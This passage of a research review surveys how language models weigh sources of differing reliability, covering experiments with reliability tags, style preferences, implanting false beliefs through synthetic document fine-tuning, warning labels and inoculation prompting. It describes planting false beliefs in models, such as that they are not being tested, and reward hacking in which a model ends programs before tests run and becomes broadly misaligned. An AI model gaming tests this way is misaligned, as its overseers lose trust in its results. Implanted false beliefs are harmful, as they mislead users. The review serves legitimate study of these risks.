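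Truth also has a larger advantage in mathematics than in most subjects, because one rule yields every right answer. No rule yields a person's birthday, so a wrong date is as easy to memorise as the right one. For isolated facts like this, a model will favour the truth only if more pages state it. Other subjects may lie somewhere in between. A false claim that a drug is harmless conflicts with hospital records and laboratory results, and training might penalise that conflict. Krestnikov's experiments don't show whether it does, because replacing every "France" with "Japan" creates few such conflicts.

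According to OpenAI's account of why models hallucinate, later training reduces some of the errors that models pick up in pretraining, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are coherent falsehoods, and in Krestnikov's experiments, training on prediction alone did not remove falsehoods of this kind.

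## Whether models learn more from sources that have proved right

Krestnikov's training texts contained no hint of who had written each solution, so a model had little to go on except how well the solutions fit together. Real text often contains such hints, such as a newspaper's name or a website's header. A model that had learned to connect some of these names with accuracy could learn a new claim more strongly when it came from one of them, even if the claim looked no more plausible than competing claims. Three teams of researchers have looked for this effect, all using invented training text, which let them control how often each claim appeared and who made it.

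### Random tags in place of sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random six-character strings, which they call tags, as sources. Each tag opens a set of short definitions, and each definition links an alias (another random string) to a famous person. The training text also contains questions and answers that refer to the same people only by alias. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on this text in two stages.

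Suppose the reliable tag is "kvoqtz" and the unreliable one is "mbruea". The training text then looks like this:

| Stage | Definition | Questions and answers about the alias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kvoqtz xyz Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra: xyz was a queen |
| 1 | mbruea abc Socrates | Do not fit Socrates: abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | kvoqtz bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | mbruea qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, each tag introduced 1,000 people. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. A model that learned this could predict the answers better, but no passage contained both a definition and a question, so it had to connect separate passages. It also had to know from pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen.

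In the second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new aliases for new people, 320 for each tag, without any questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fit the person in the definition. A model that had internalised both of the new definitions above, meaning it treated them as true when answering related questions, would answer that bgn and qwe were both scientists.

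The model got more answers right about aliases with the reliable tag, a difference the researchers describe as small but significant. They repeated the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, aliases and groups of people, so the spelling of a particular tag or alias can't explain the result. The gap was wider when they asked directly for a name, as in "What is the name of bgn?", although the model got fewer of these questions right overall.

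The loss on both kinds of definition was practically the same, so the model seems to have memorised them equally well and differed only in how much it used them. The students in Hovland and Weiss's study likewise learned the facts equally well from either source, though one source at first persuaded more of them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some algorithms do this by searching for parameters from which later training will generalise well. The effect is implicit because the researchers used no such algorithm, and ordinary next-token training was enough to change how the model learned from later text.

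The model didn't handle the unreliable tag perfectly, though. If a tag is always wrong, a listener can learn from "mbruea abc Socrates" only that abc is not Socrates. That rules out one person among thousands, so she can safely ignore the definition. But in the first stage, the model answered questions about aliases defined with this tag slightly less well than questions about aliases with no definition. It had learned some of the false definitions, and the researchers think this was probably because the alias and the name were next to each other.

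### What strengthens or removes the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less dependable by varying the share of reliable-tag definitions that agreed with the answers. The two tags' accuracies always added up to 100%, so when the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the unreliable one was right 5% of the time. When both were right half the time, the model treated them alike. The more their accuracy differed, the more differently the model used the two kinds of definition.

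At 95%, the tag influenced the model more than the evidence about a particular alias did. The model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training included five answers about each of these aliases. Either all five answers fit the person in the definition or none did, so a careful reader could have rejected a false definition after one answer. Clément's four- and five-year-olds did better, tending to believe their own eyes over the reliable puppet.

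The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can only learn that an answer does not fit Socrates if it already knows something about Socrates. They also found the effect in LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, another open model. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. They also count T5, which has a different architecture, as a replication, but that evidence is poor. In the two-stage test on films and books, T5 appeared to show no effect.

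The effect also depends on word order. The definitions normally gave the tag first, then the alias, then the person. When the person came before the alias, the model could hardly name anyone and showed no effect on the naming questions. Other researchers had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which they call the reversal curse. When the tag came last, the effect disappeared on the naming questions and was weaker on the others.

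The last result makes sense because a model reads from left to right. When it predicts "Darwin", it has not yet reached a tag that comes afterwards, so how strongly training pushes it toward "Darwin" at that point cannot depend on the tag. The same would be true of a publisher's name at the foot of a web page. A late warning also has less lasting influence on people, as the sleeper effect showed.

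The hardest result to explain is that, on the naming questions, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before the second stage than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model again did better with the reliable tag. One possible explanation for the new tag's advantage is interference. The model had already seen the reliable tag in front of a thousand other names, which may have made it harder to attach one more. Another is that the first stage taught the model to rely less on the unreliable tag but not more on the reliable one.

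The effect doesn't require pretraining on natural language. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on definitions that linked aliases to numbers from 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight, and found a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 runs. An image network also showed the effect when the researchers replaced the tags with patterns of black and white squares at the top of each picture, as long as the network trained on at least 50 definitions.

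In the experiment with numbers, the definitions helped when there were 12 training questions for each alias. With more questions, the model could reach 99% accuracy from the questions alone, and the definitions made no difference in either stage. If real text works the same way, a source's record should matter most for claims that appear rarely, such as a new warning about a drug, and least for facts that thousands of pages repeat.

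The researchers also put each definition in the prompt, directly before its question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, even for aliases it had not seen before. Here the model weighted sources within the prompt, so the result is not evidence that training on the definitions works the same way.

### Why training on one source might have more effect

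Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. The gradient of a text's loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and each training step goes against it. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias, including its answer. A small step of size η on the definition then changes the loss on the question by approximately

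−η g_D · g_Q = −η |g_D| |g_Q| cos θ,

where |g_D| and |g_Q| are the lengths of the gradients and θ is the angle between them. If the gradients point in similar directions, cos θ is close to 1, and a step that makes the definition more probable also makes the right answer more probable. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0, and the step does nothing for the answer.

The hypothesis is that the first stage brings these gradients closer together for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. To test this, the researchers took a model that had finished only the first stage and computed its gradients for definitions and questions from the second. The gradients were better aligned for the reliable tag. They were also longer, which by the formula should add to the effect. The squared distance between the gradients was either no different between the tags or larger for the reliable tag, but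 longer gradients can be farther apart even when they point in more similar directions.

The reason the gradients become aligned is less clear. Training normally uses small random batches of text, and earlier work by Samuel Smith and colleagues showed that this favours parameters at which different batches have similar gradients, though less so as the batches get larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that implicit meta-learning also weakened with larger batches, and practically disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole training set. But the model's answers also got worse overall, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. The effect of batch size matters for pretraining, where developers usually use much larger batches, although these are still a tiny fraction of the corpus.

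The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn in the first stage to retrieve the reliable kind when it answers questions. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in a form it has already learned to retrieve.

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations while it read a question about an alias. If the model checks which tag came with the alias, a probe might be able to detect the tag. With the normal word order, the probes could detect neither the tag nor whether the alias had a definition at all. When the alias came before the tag, both probes succeeded. They conclude that in the normal case the model probably doesn't work out an alias's tag when it answers. It may still retrieve only from the places where reliable definitions are stored,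 and get noise for every other alias, but they find it odd that a probe cannot then distinguish the noise from a definition.

Later work suggests that a model's activations can carry some information about the circumstances in which it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages on different sets of facts. The average activations for the facts in each stage lay along a straight line in training order, and the model could use this information directly. This makes it more plausible that a model could store a fact together with something about its origin. However, the study examined when the model learned each fact, not who stated it, and did not vary how reliable the facts were.

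It is tempting to say that the model learns what the tags mean, so that "kvoqtz" comes to mean something like "the following is true". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading helpful but don't consider it an explanation, since it would not have let them predict the result. The training loss does not reward a model for carrying the meaning over to people about whom it sees no questions. They also tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model used the "is" statements more on naming questions, but not on questions about attributes such as a person's country. (The next section looks at text that is openly marked as false.)

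Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, suggest another explanation. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for something observed, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers rain. It is out of context if the facts needed for the inference come from training rather than the prompt. A model that had learned how reliable each of the two tags had been might treat a new definition as something to explain, and the best explanation for one with the reliable tag would be that it is true.

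Their experiments show that a model can sometimes make such inferences, but they do not test this one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked its name. It answered "Pangolin" more often than without the conversation. For the chatbot that used mostly words beginning with vowels, seeing examples made the right name less likely. Because the ability worked for only one of the three chatbots, it is a shaky basis for explaining how models learn from sources in general.

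### Two news sources that disagree

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which named sources contradict each other. The paper as a whole is about whether models can use facts from training that a prompt doesn't mention, such as descriptions of the safety tests they are taking. A model can use such facts well only if it has learned which descriptions to rely on.

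The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which describe each chatbot differently. TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it answers with antonyms. For 40 chatbots, the training text also contains descriptions that name no outlet and agree with one of the two. The other 20 have only the two conflicting reports. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and asked it what each of these 20 does. The table shows how often it gave TechNews's version, averaged over five runs.

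| Share of unsigned descriptions that agree with TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These scores are much higher than any in the experiments with tags, but they measure something easier. The model has to give one answer, and somebody who thinks TechNews is right three times out of four should choose its version every time. A score of 92% therefore shows which outlet the model followed, but not how strongly it favoured that outlet's claims. If the model treated both outlets alike, the score in the last row should be 50% rather than 60%. With only 20 chatbots, the difference could be chance, or GPT-3 may have started with a slight preference for claims about chatbots from an outlet with "Tech" in its name.

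The result also has a less ambitious explanation. The unsigned descriptions in effect come from a third writer, who usually agrees with TechNews, and the model may simply have learned to predict what that writer would say. If so, the experiment demonstrates source modelling, and the model could have stored the BusinessNews reports just as firmly as the TechNews ones. The same explanation could apply to the questions and answers in the experiment with tags. The difference may not matter much in practice, since users' questions usually name no source either, and users are affected by which version the model gives them.

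The model only had to recall a description. In another experiment, where no source was unreliable, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 would act on what it had read, for instance by answering in German when prompted as Pangolin. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. When the researchers combined this harder test with unreliable sources, their early results were inconclusive. These experiments show that a model can follow the better source when asked what a chatbot does, which is a weak form of internalising that source's claims, but they have not shown the stronger form, in which the model acts on those claims.

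### Newspapers, novels and bad spelling

Neither experiment shows whether pretraining alone leads a model to favor some sources over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this in LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. They invented 1,000 people, wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and presented the two sets in different styles. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text, and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style text that opens with "Once upon a time".

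Each version appeared in five differently worded biographies, so neither was more frequent. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to short statements of each version. The preference score is the percentage of facts for which the model assigned the first style's version the higher probability, so 50% means no preference. To check whether the model merely favoured text that resembled the test, they tested it with both plain statements and statements in the style of a novel.

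| Comparison | Plain test statements | Novel-style test statements |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Good spelling over bad spelling | 59.5% | not reported |

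The two formal styles beat the two informal ones by about 10 to 15 points, with almost no difference within either pair. Similarity between a style and the test statements doesn't explain this, because the novel lost even when the test statements sounded like a novel. Formal style is also one of the features that Joshi and colleagues thought truthful writers might share.

Results varied widely around the averages, both by type of fact and by model. Newspapers were chosen over novels for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers, and bad spelling made no real difference to what the model learned about people's majors. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model chose newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a Chinese version of the data, did so 57.2% of the time. Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers more strongly.

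Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns from pretraining which kinds of text are credible, and that this makes it learn less from novels. A simpler possible explanation is that some styles make facts easier to learn. A newspaper may put fewer words between a person's name and her birthday, and misspelled words may get in the way of the facts around them. The researchers also trained the model on each style separately, with no conflicting text, and it learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports. They count this as further evidence of a preference, but the same result would appear if those styles were simply easier to learn from.

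### Trust that follows the majority

Invented newspaper names avoid this problem, because one is about as easy to read as another. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 make up two sets of newspaper names, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names. The biographies were otherwise in a neutral style. For some of the people, the training text also contained neutral biographies that named no newspaper and agreed with either A or B. For the rest, it contained only one biography from each set, and the researchers measured the model's preference on these people.

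When the neutral biographies agreed with A and B equally often, the score was close to 50%. As more of them agreed with A, the model more often gave A's version the higher probability, even for people no neutral biography mentioned. This preference grew during training and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography instead of the start, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two sets, which fits the result for tags that came last.

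Models can also use clues other than a source's name. In another version, every biography cited the same *Global News*, but the volume number was below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B. The model again learned to favour whichever group agreed with the majority, though it had to compare numbers to tell the groups apart. A real model might similarly learn that a medical site was dependable until a certain year, although nobody has tested this on real pages.

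Finally, Li and colleagues tried to undo the model's preference for newspapers over novels by adding neutral biographies as before. When these agreed equally often with both styles, the preference disappeared. When nine out of ten agreed with the novels, it reversed. So a modest amount of fine-tuning on invented people could overturn whatever LLaMA 2 had learned about newspapers in pretraining.

Li and colleagues conclude that models favour features that tend to appear in text that agrees with the rest of the data, and that they favour newspapers because what newspapers print usually matches other text. The reversal partly supports this, since it shows that agreement is enough to change a preference, but it doesn't show that agreement created the preference in pretraining. Testing that would require changing what a model reads in pretraining, which Li and colleagues say would have cost too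 much.

### Agreement, usefulness and truth

"Reliable" means much the same thing in all three studies. A tag is reliable if the answers elsewhere fit its definitions, TechNews is reliable if unsigned descriptions repeat it, and a newspaper is reliable if most of the neutral biographies agree with it. In each study, the researchers decided which source would be right by writing other text that agreed with it. As in the earlier example of two groups of writers, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change what the models learn.

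Agreement with other text is a good guide to a source's reliability only if the writers did not copy one another, and none of these experiments required a model to allow for copying. The neutral biographies that swayed LLaMA 2 were rewordings of the same invented facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent, and that someone could exploit this deliberately.

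A source can be useful for predicting other text without being true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues motivate their work with the example that knowing a Wikipedia article is more useful for predicting a wide range of text than knowing a post on the message board 4chan. But knowing the Sherlock Holmes stories also helps to predict many pages that mention Baker Street, almost all of which agree with the stories. A model that learned most strongly from whatever helped to predict other text would therefore learn a lot of fiction too, and would need some other way of knowing that Holmes did not exist.

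The size of the effects is also a reason for caution. In the cleanest design, with random tags, the difference was small, and it shrank or vanished when the tag came last or when the model had other evidence. The sources also had unusually clear records. Each tag introduced a thousand definitions in the same format and was always right or always wrong, whereas a real website is right about some things and wrong about others, and a model may see only a handful of its pages. A model could get around this by grouping sites that share a style, but then a careful amateur would suffer for writing informally, and a fraud with good grammar would benefit. (Developers can also add a source label themselves, by putting a page's web domain at its start, which a later section discusses.)

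The models are also old, with GPT-3 dating from 2020 and Pythia and LLaMA 2 from 2023. Larger Pythia models showed stronger effects in two of the studies, so current models may well show stronger effects too, but this extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger version of any of the three experiments or a replication on newer models. The 2025 work on abduction used a newer model but did not vary the reliability of its sources.

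## What models learn from training text marked as false

In the experiments with tags and newspapers, a model could learn that a source was unreliable only from other text that contradicted it. A label at the top of a page, such as "this story is invented", is more direct. An adult who reads the label knows not to repeat the story as news, but she may still absorb parts of it, as Marsh and Fazio's readers did after a warning.

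The prediction loss treats such a label as a few more tokens. In the sentence "It is false that this blood-pressure drug can damage the liver", the target after "damage the" is still "liver", so training raises the probability of that word. A model could learn to expect "liver" only after words like "it is false that", but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

Models have trouble with negation even when it is in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. An example is answering "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" People use the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas the models only suppressed it, sometimes too weakly.

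### Implanting a false claim

To find out how labeling text as false affects a model, researchers need a reliable way to make a model learn a falsehood. One such method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model is fine-tuned on many generated documents that presuppose a chosen claim. Rowan Wang and colleagues described it in 2025 on a blog of the AI company Anthropic. Safety researchers use it to study how a model behaves when it falsely believes something, such as that nobody is testing it.

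*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers prepared a description of a world in which it was true, and another model wrote news articles, academic papers and textbook passages set in that world. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, which helped keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

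They tested in three ways whether a model had absorbed a false claim. One test checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it. For example, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The models used most of the false claims in such tasks. A model that had been taught a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

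The researchers also tested whether the models would give up the false claims under pressure. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions over a four-turn debate, the fine-tuned models often argued back with details from the invented world. Extra reasoning also made little difference. But an ordinary model given the same claims in its prompt often abandoned them under this kind of pressure.

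The third test used linear probes. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
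|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Caught most |
| Absurdity | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Caught most |

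The model may still believe a claim that the probe catches. The invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to those words. Belief could also depend on the question. The model that was taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but named it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

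The model's existing knowledge gave it some protection. How likely it was to give a false answer before fine-tuning was a good predictor of how firmly it learned the claim. This resembles a plausibility check, but only in the sense that earlier training is hard to overwrite.

### Adding a warning

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with labels that gave the falsehood away.

| Label | Where it appeared | Effect |
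|---|---|---|
| Notice that the document is synthetic and meant to instil a false belief | Top of every document | Weakened only absurd claims |
| "This is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Top of every document | Weakened only absurd claims |
| Summary of the story that pointed out its false parts | Top of every document | Weakened only absurd claims |
| Notice that the information is false | User's question or model's reply in training chats | Weakened only absurd claims |
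| Instruction to pretend that the story is true | Top of every document | Blocked absurd claims and weakened others on one test |
| Instruction to pretend that the story is true | Start of every training chat | Blocked all claims |

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warnings and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model either doesn't use this ability during training, or uses it and learns the claim anyway.

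Llama also learned claims from invented documents without a warning, even though before fine-tuning it rated most of them as very likely machine-written, often nearly as strongly as those with a warning at the top. After fine-tuning, it rated documents about its own implanted claim as more realistic than before, and in some cases more realistic than real web pages. Teaching the model about synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post that described it, gave it no protection against learning the claims.

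Naming better or worse sources in the documents also made no clear difference. The researchers replaced the invented people and institutions with famous or believable fictional ones, or removed them. The only change that lowered belief somewhat was replacing technical language with everyday language, and it also made the documents more generic.

These results resemble those for distracted readers, whose prior knowledge protected them from falsehoods better than labels such as red print did. But attentive readers can usually use the label, and model training has no equivalent of paying attention.

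The set-up made it hard for the labels to work, though. Each claim appeared in 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, and the text mixed in with them was not chosen to contradict it. When a false claim appears on the web, other pages usually state the truth.

Some labels may work better than a plain denial. gabeorosan, a user of the online forum LessWrong, ran informal fine-tuning experiments inspired by a paper on "negation neglect". Adding the sentence "The document below is false" had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, significantly reduced how far the model came to believe the claim. gabeorosan's explanation is that these framings look more like text the model saw in earlier training. This is plausible, but an informal post is weak evidence for it.

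### Whether the model still registers the claim as false

A model might repeat a false claim while still representing it internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for such a representation in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They aimed to build a single model that would treat any statement in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen answered simple questions as though a false statement there were true, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time. After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 false claims, with each claim placed in that part of the prompt, it did so 86% of the time for new claims.

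A Jacobian lens translates activations in a model's middle layers into words. In the original model, the lens produced words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" much more often when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained none. In the fine-tuned model, it produced these words no more often for a false statement in the special part of the prompt than for a true one. Separate models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single claim, stopped registering that claim as false but still registered other false claims.

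In a second test, a user objected twice and cited reliable sources. The models trained on a single claim stood by it most often. The model trained on many claims to accept statements from its prompt did so less often, even though it showed no internal sign of doubt, and the original model given the same statement did so least often. The absence of words like "false" is therefore weak evidence of a firm belief.

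Fine-tuning on a single invented claim also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether things such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, were real or fictional. The model trained on many claims, each tied to a prompt, kept most of its ability to tell them apart.

### From a false statement to a decision

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found with a guessing game that repeating a falsehood when asked and using it to decide something are different effects. They fine-tuned eight models on text that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. For comparison, they trained matching models on true statements. In the game, a fixed procedure put seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities to the model, then used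 the answers to pick the country's capital from eight cards.

In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models gave the false one a higher probability 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for the matching models. But the share of correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so other wrong answers replaced many of the correct ones.

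This looks inconsistent with the finding that implanted claims affected oven code and budget estimates. The training text probably explains part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of one description could answer direct questions about the claim, but that training on varied documents made it much better at using the claim elsewhere. Short statements about capitals are more like the paraphrases than like the varied documents.

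Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers trained a version of Qwen on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text.

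Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for the number would have missed the other 8. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. The false story appeared in 58.3% of answers when the passages mentioned arson arrests but gave the correct number, 24. It appeared in none of the answers when the passages gave the number 183 but described the charges accurately.

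Corrections that come after the false training are less dependable. Further training that left out the false statements didn't remove them. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the true capitals instead, it went back to preferring them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A model given the same extra training without first being trained on the false statements scored 88.4%. The false capitals had not come back, since the rule picked them on only 25 of 825 boards, but the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative.

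That result comes from one model and three runs, in which false statements replaced the true ones. In another experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, and accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. So the collapse may be specific to the first setup.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, paired 1,611 fact-checked falsehoods with corrections and mixed them with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. They trained the models to produce the correction or refuse to endorse the claim. Across four models, the average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims but 61.8% of political ones.

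These scores don't show that the models became better at telling true from false. The researchers did not report how often the models rejected true claims, and they left the risk of excessive refusal to future work. A model that had learned to answer "that is false" more often would do better on both tests, and TruthfulQA is especially easy to improve on in this way.

### Inoculation prompting

The instruction to pretend, the only label that blocked every implanted claim, resembles inoculation prompting, a technique for stopping bad behaviour from spreading. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, preceded by an instruction that asks for that behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the technique in October 2025. In one of them, Tan and colleagues tested it on the emergent misalignment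 that follows training on insecure code. A prompt that mentioned insecure code reduced the misalignment, as did a more general description of the behaviour, but an irrelevant prompt did not.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, includes a rough theory that the best instruction is the one that, before fine-tuning, most increases the unwanted behaviour in the model while increasing the wanted behaviour least.

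This may work because the loss pushes a model hardest toward text to which it assigns a low probability. If an instruction to behave badly already makes the harmful answer likely, training on that answer changes the model little.

An instruction that doesn't produce the behaviour should therefore offer little protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to make models give bad medical advice often failed, perhaps because the models refuse harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

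Inoculation doesn't erase what the model has learned. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours in versions of Qwen and found that they returned most strongly after prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model had tied the bad behaviour to the word more than to its meaning, so prompts containing the word brought the behaviour back, often even when they negated the word.

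It also matters whether the framing is in the prompt or in other training documents. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learn to cheat like this can become broadly misaligned. An instruction during training that described the cheating as acceptable prevented this. (Golechha and colleagues, who tried the same approach on other models, found no measurable benefit.)

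Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance, through 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Other synthetic documents did teach the model to associate cheating with particular ethical views that it hadn't linked with cheating before. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can form new associations more easily than it can override old ones. A model can therefore pass Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief and still respond to later training as if it lacked the belief.

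### Which labels reduce uptake

The loss also helps explain why an instruction to pretend worked and a warning did not. A warning that a document is false doesn't identify the false claim, so the model still has no particular reason to expect "450°F". Training therefore pushes it toward that answer almost as hard as it would without the warning. The instruction to pretend came with the whole false story and a request to answer accordingly, which would make "450°F" likely from the start.

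This explanation doesn't account for the result with one of the warnings, which also summarised the false story. The model could have used that summary to predict the document, but it still came to treat the plausible claims as true. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction in a chat worked because it gave the model a role, and that training then changed how the model plays that role but not its ordinary answers. A document with a warning on top still reads like a sincere news article and gives the model no such role. The two explanations are compatible, because giving the model a role is one way to make a false statement likely. Researchers could help separate them by measuring how probable each label makes the claim before fine-tuning and testing whether that predicts what the model learns.

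A label's effect probably also depends on what the model has already learned about it. The random tags reduced uptake only after the model had learned from a thousand definitions which one to ignore. Pretraining gives the model similar evidence about a famous novelist's name, because it includes her stories alongside pages that contradict them, but it gives no such evidence about a notice from Makebelievistan. This would fit gabeorosan's result and explain why Slocum and colleagues found no effect from changing the names in their documents, since both real and invented experts normally appear in pretraining as people who are right.

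Few web pages tell their readers to pretend, and falsehoods are most often labeled by a rebuttal, such as a fact-checker's article. Joshi and colleagues hoped that models could use such verdicts to sort true statements from false ones. The experiments with warnings suggest that the verdict alone would do little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim. After training on the corrected bushfire posts, the model left the arson story out of nearly all its answers, so a fact-checker's account of what actually happened may help more than the word "false".

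## How real training corpora are filtered and labelled by source

A developer who cannot get a model to discount a false page can leave the page out of the training corpus. The model is trained to predict every passage in the corpus, but developers decide which passages to include, how often the model sees each one, and whether a label naming the source comes before it. These decisions could protect a model from false information in some of the ways that vigilance protects an adult, depending on what the developers select for.

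### How often a model sees each source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI prepared the training data for GPT-3. The developers took 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. They chose pages that resembled reference texts they considered high quality, and removed near-duplicates. They then added four smaller collections and sampled some of them far more often than their size would warrant.

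| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share of training | Passes through the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

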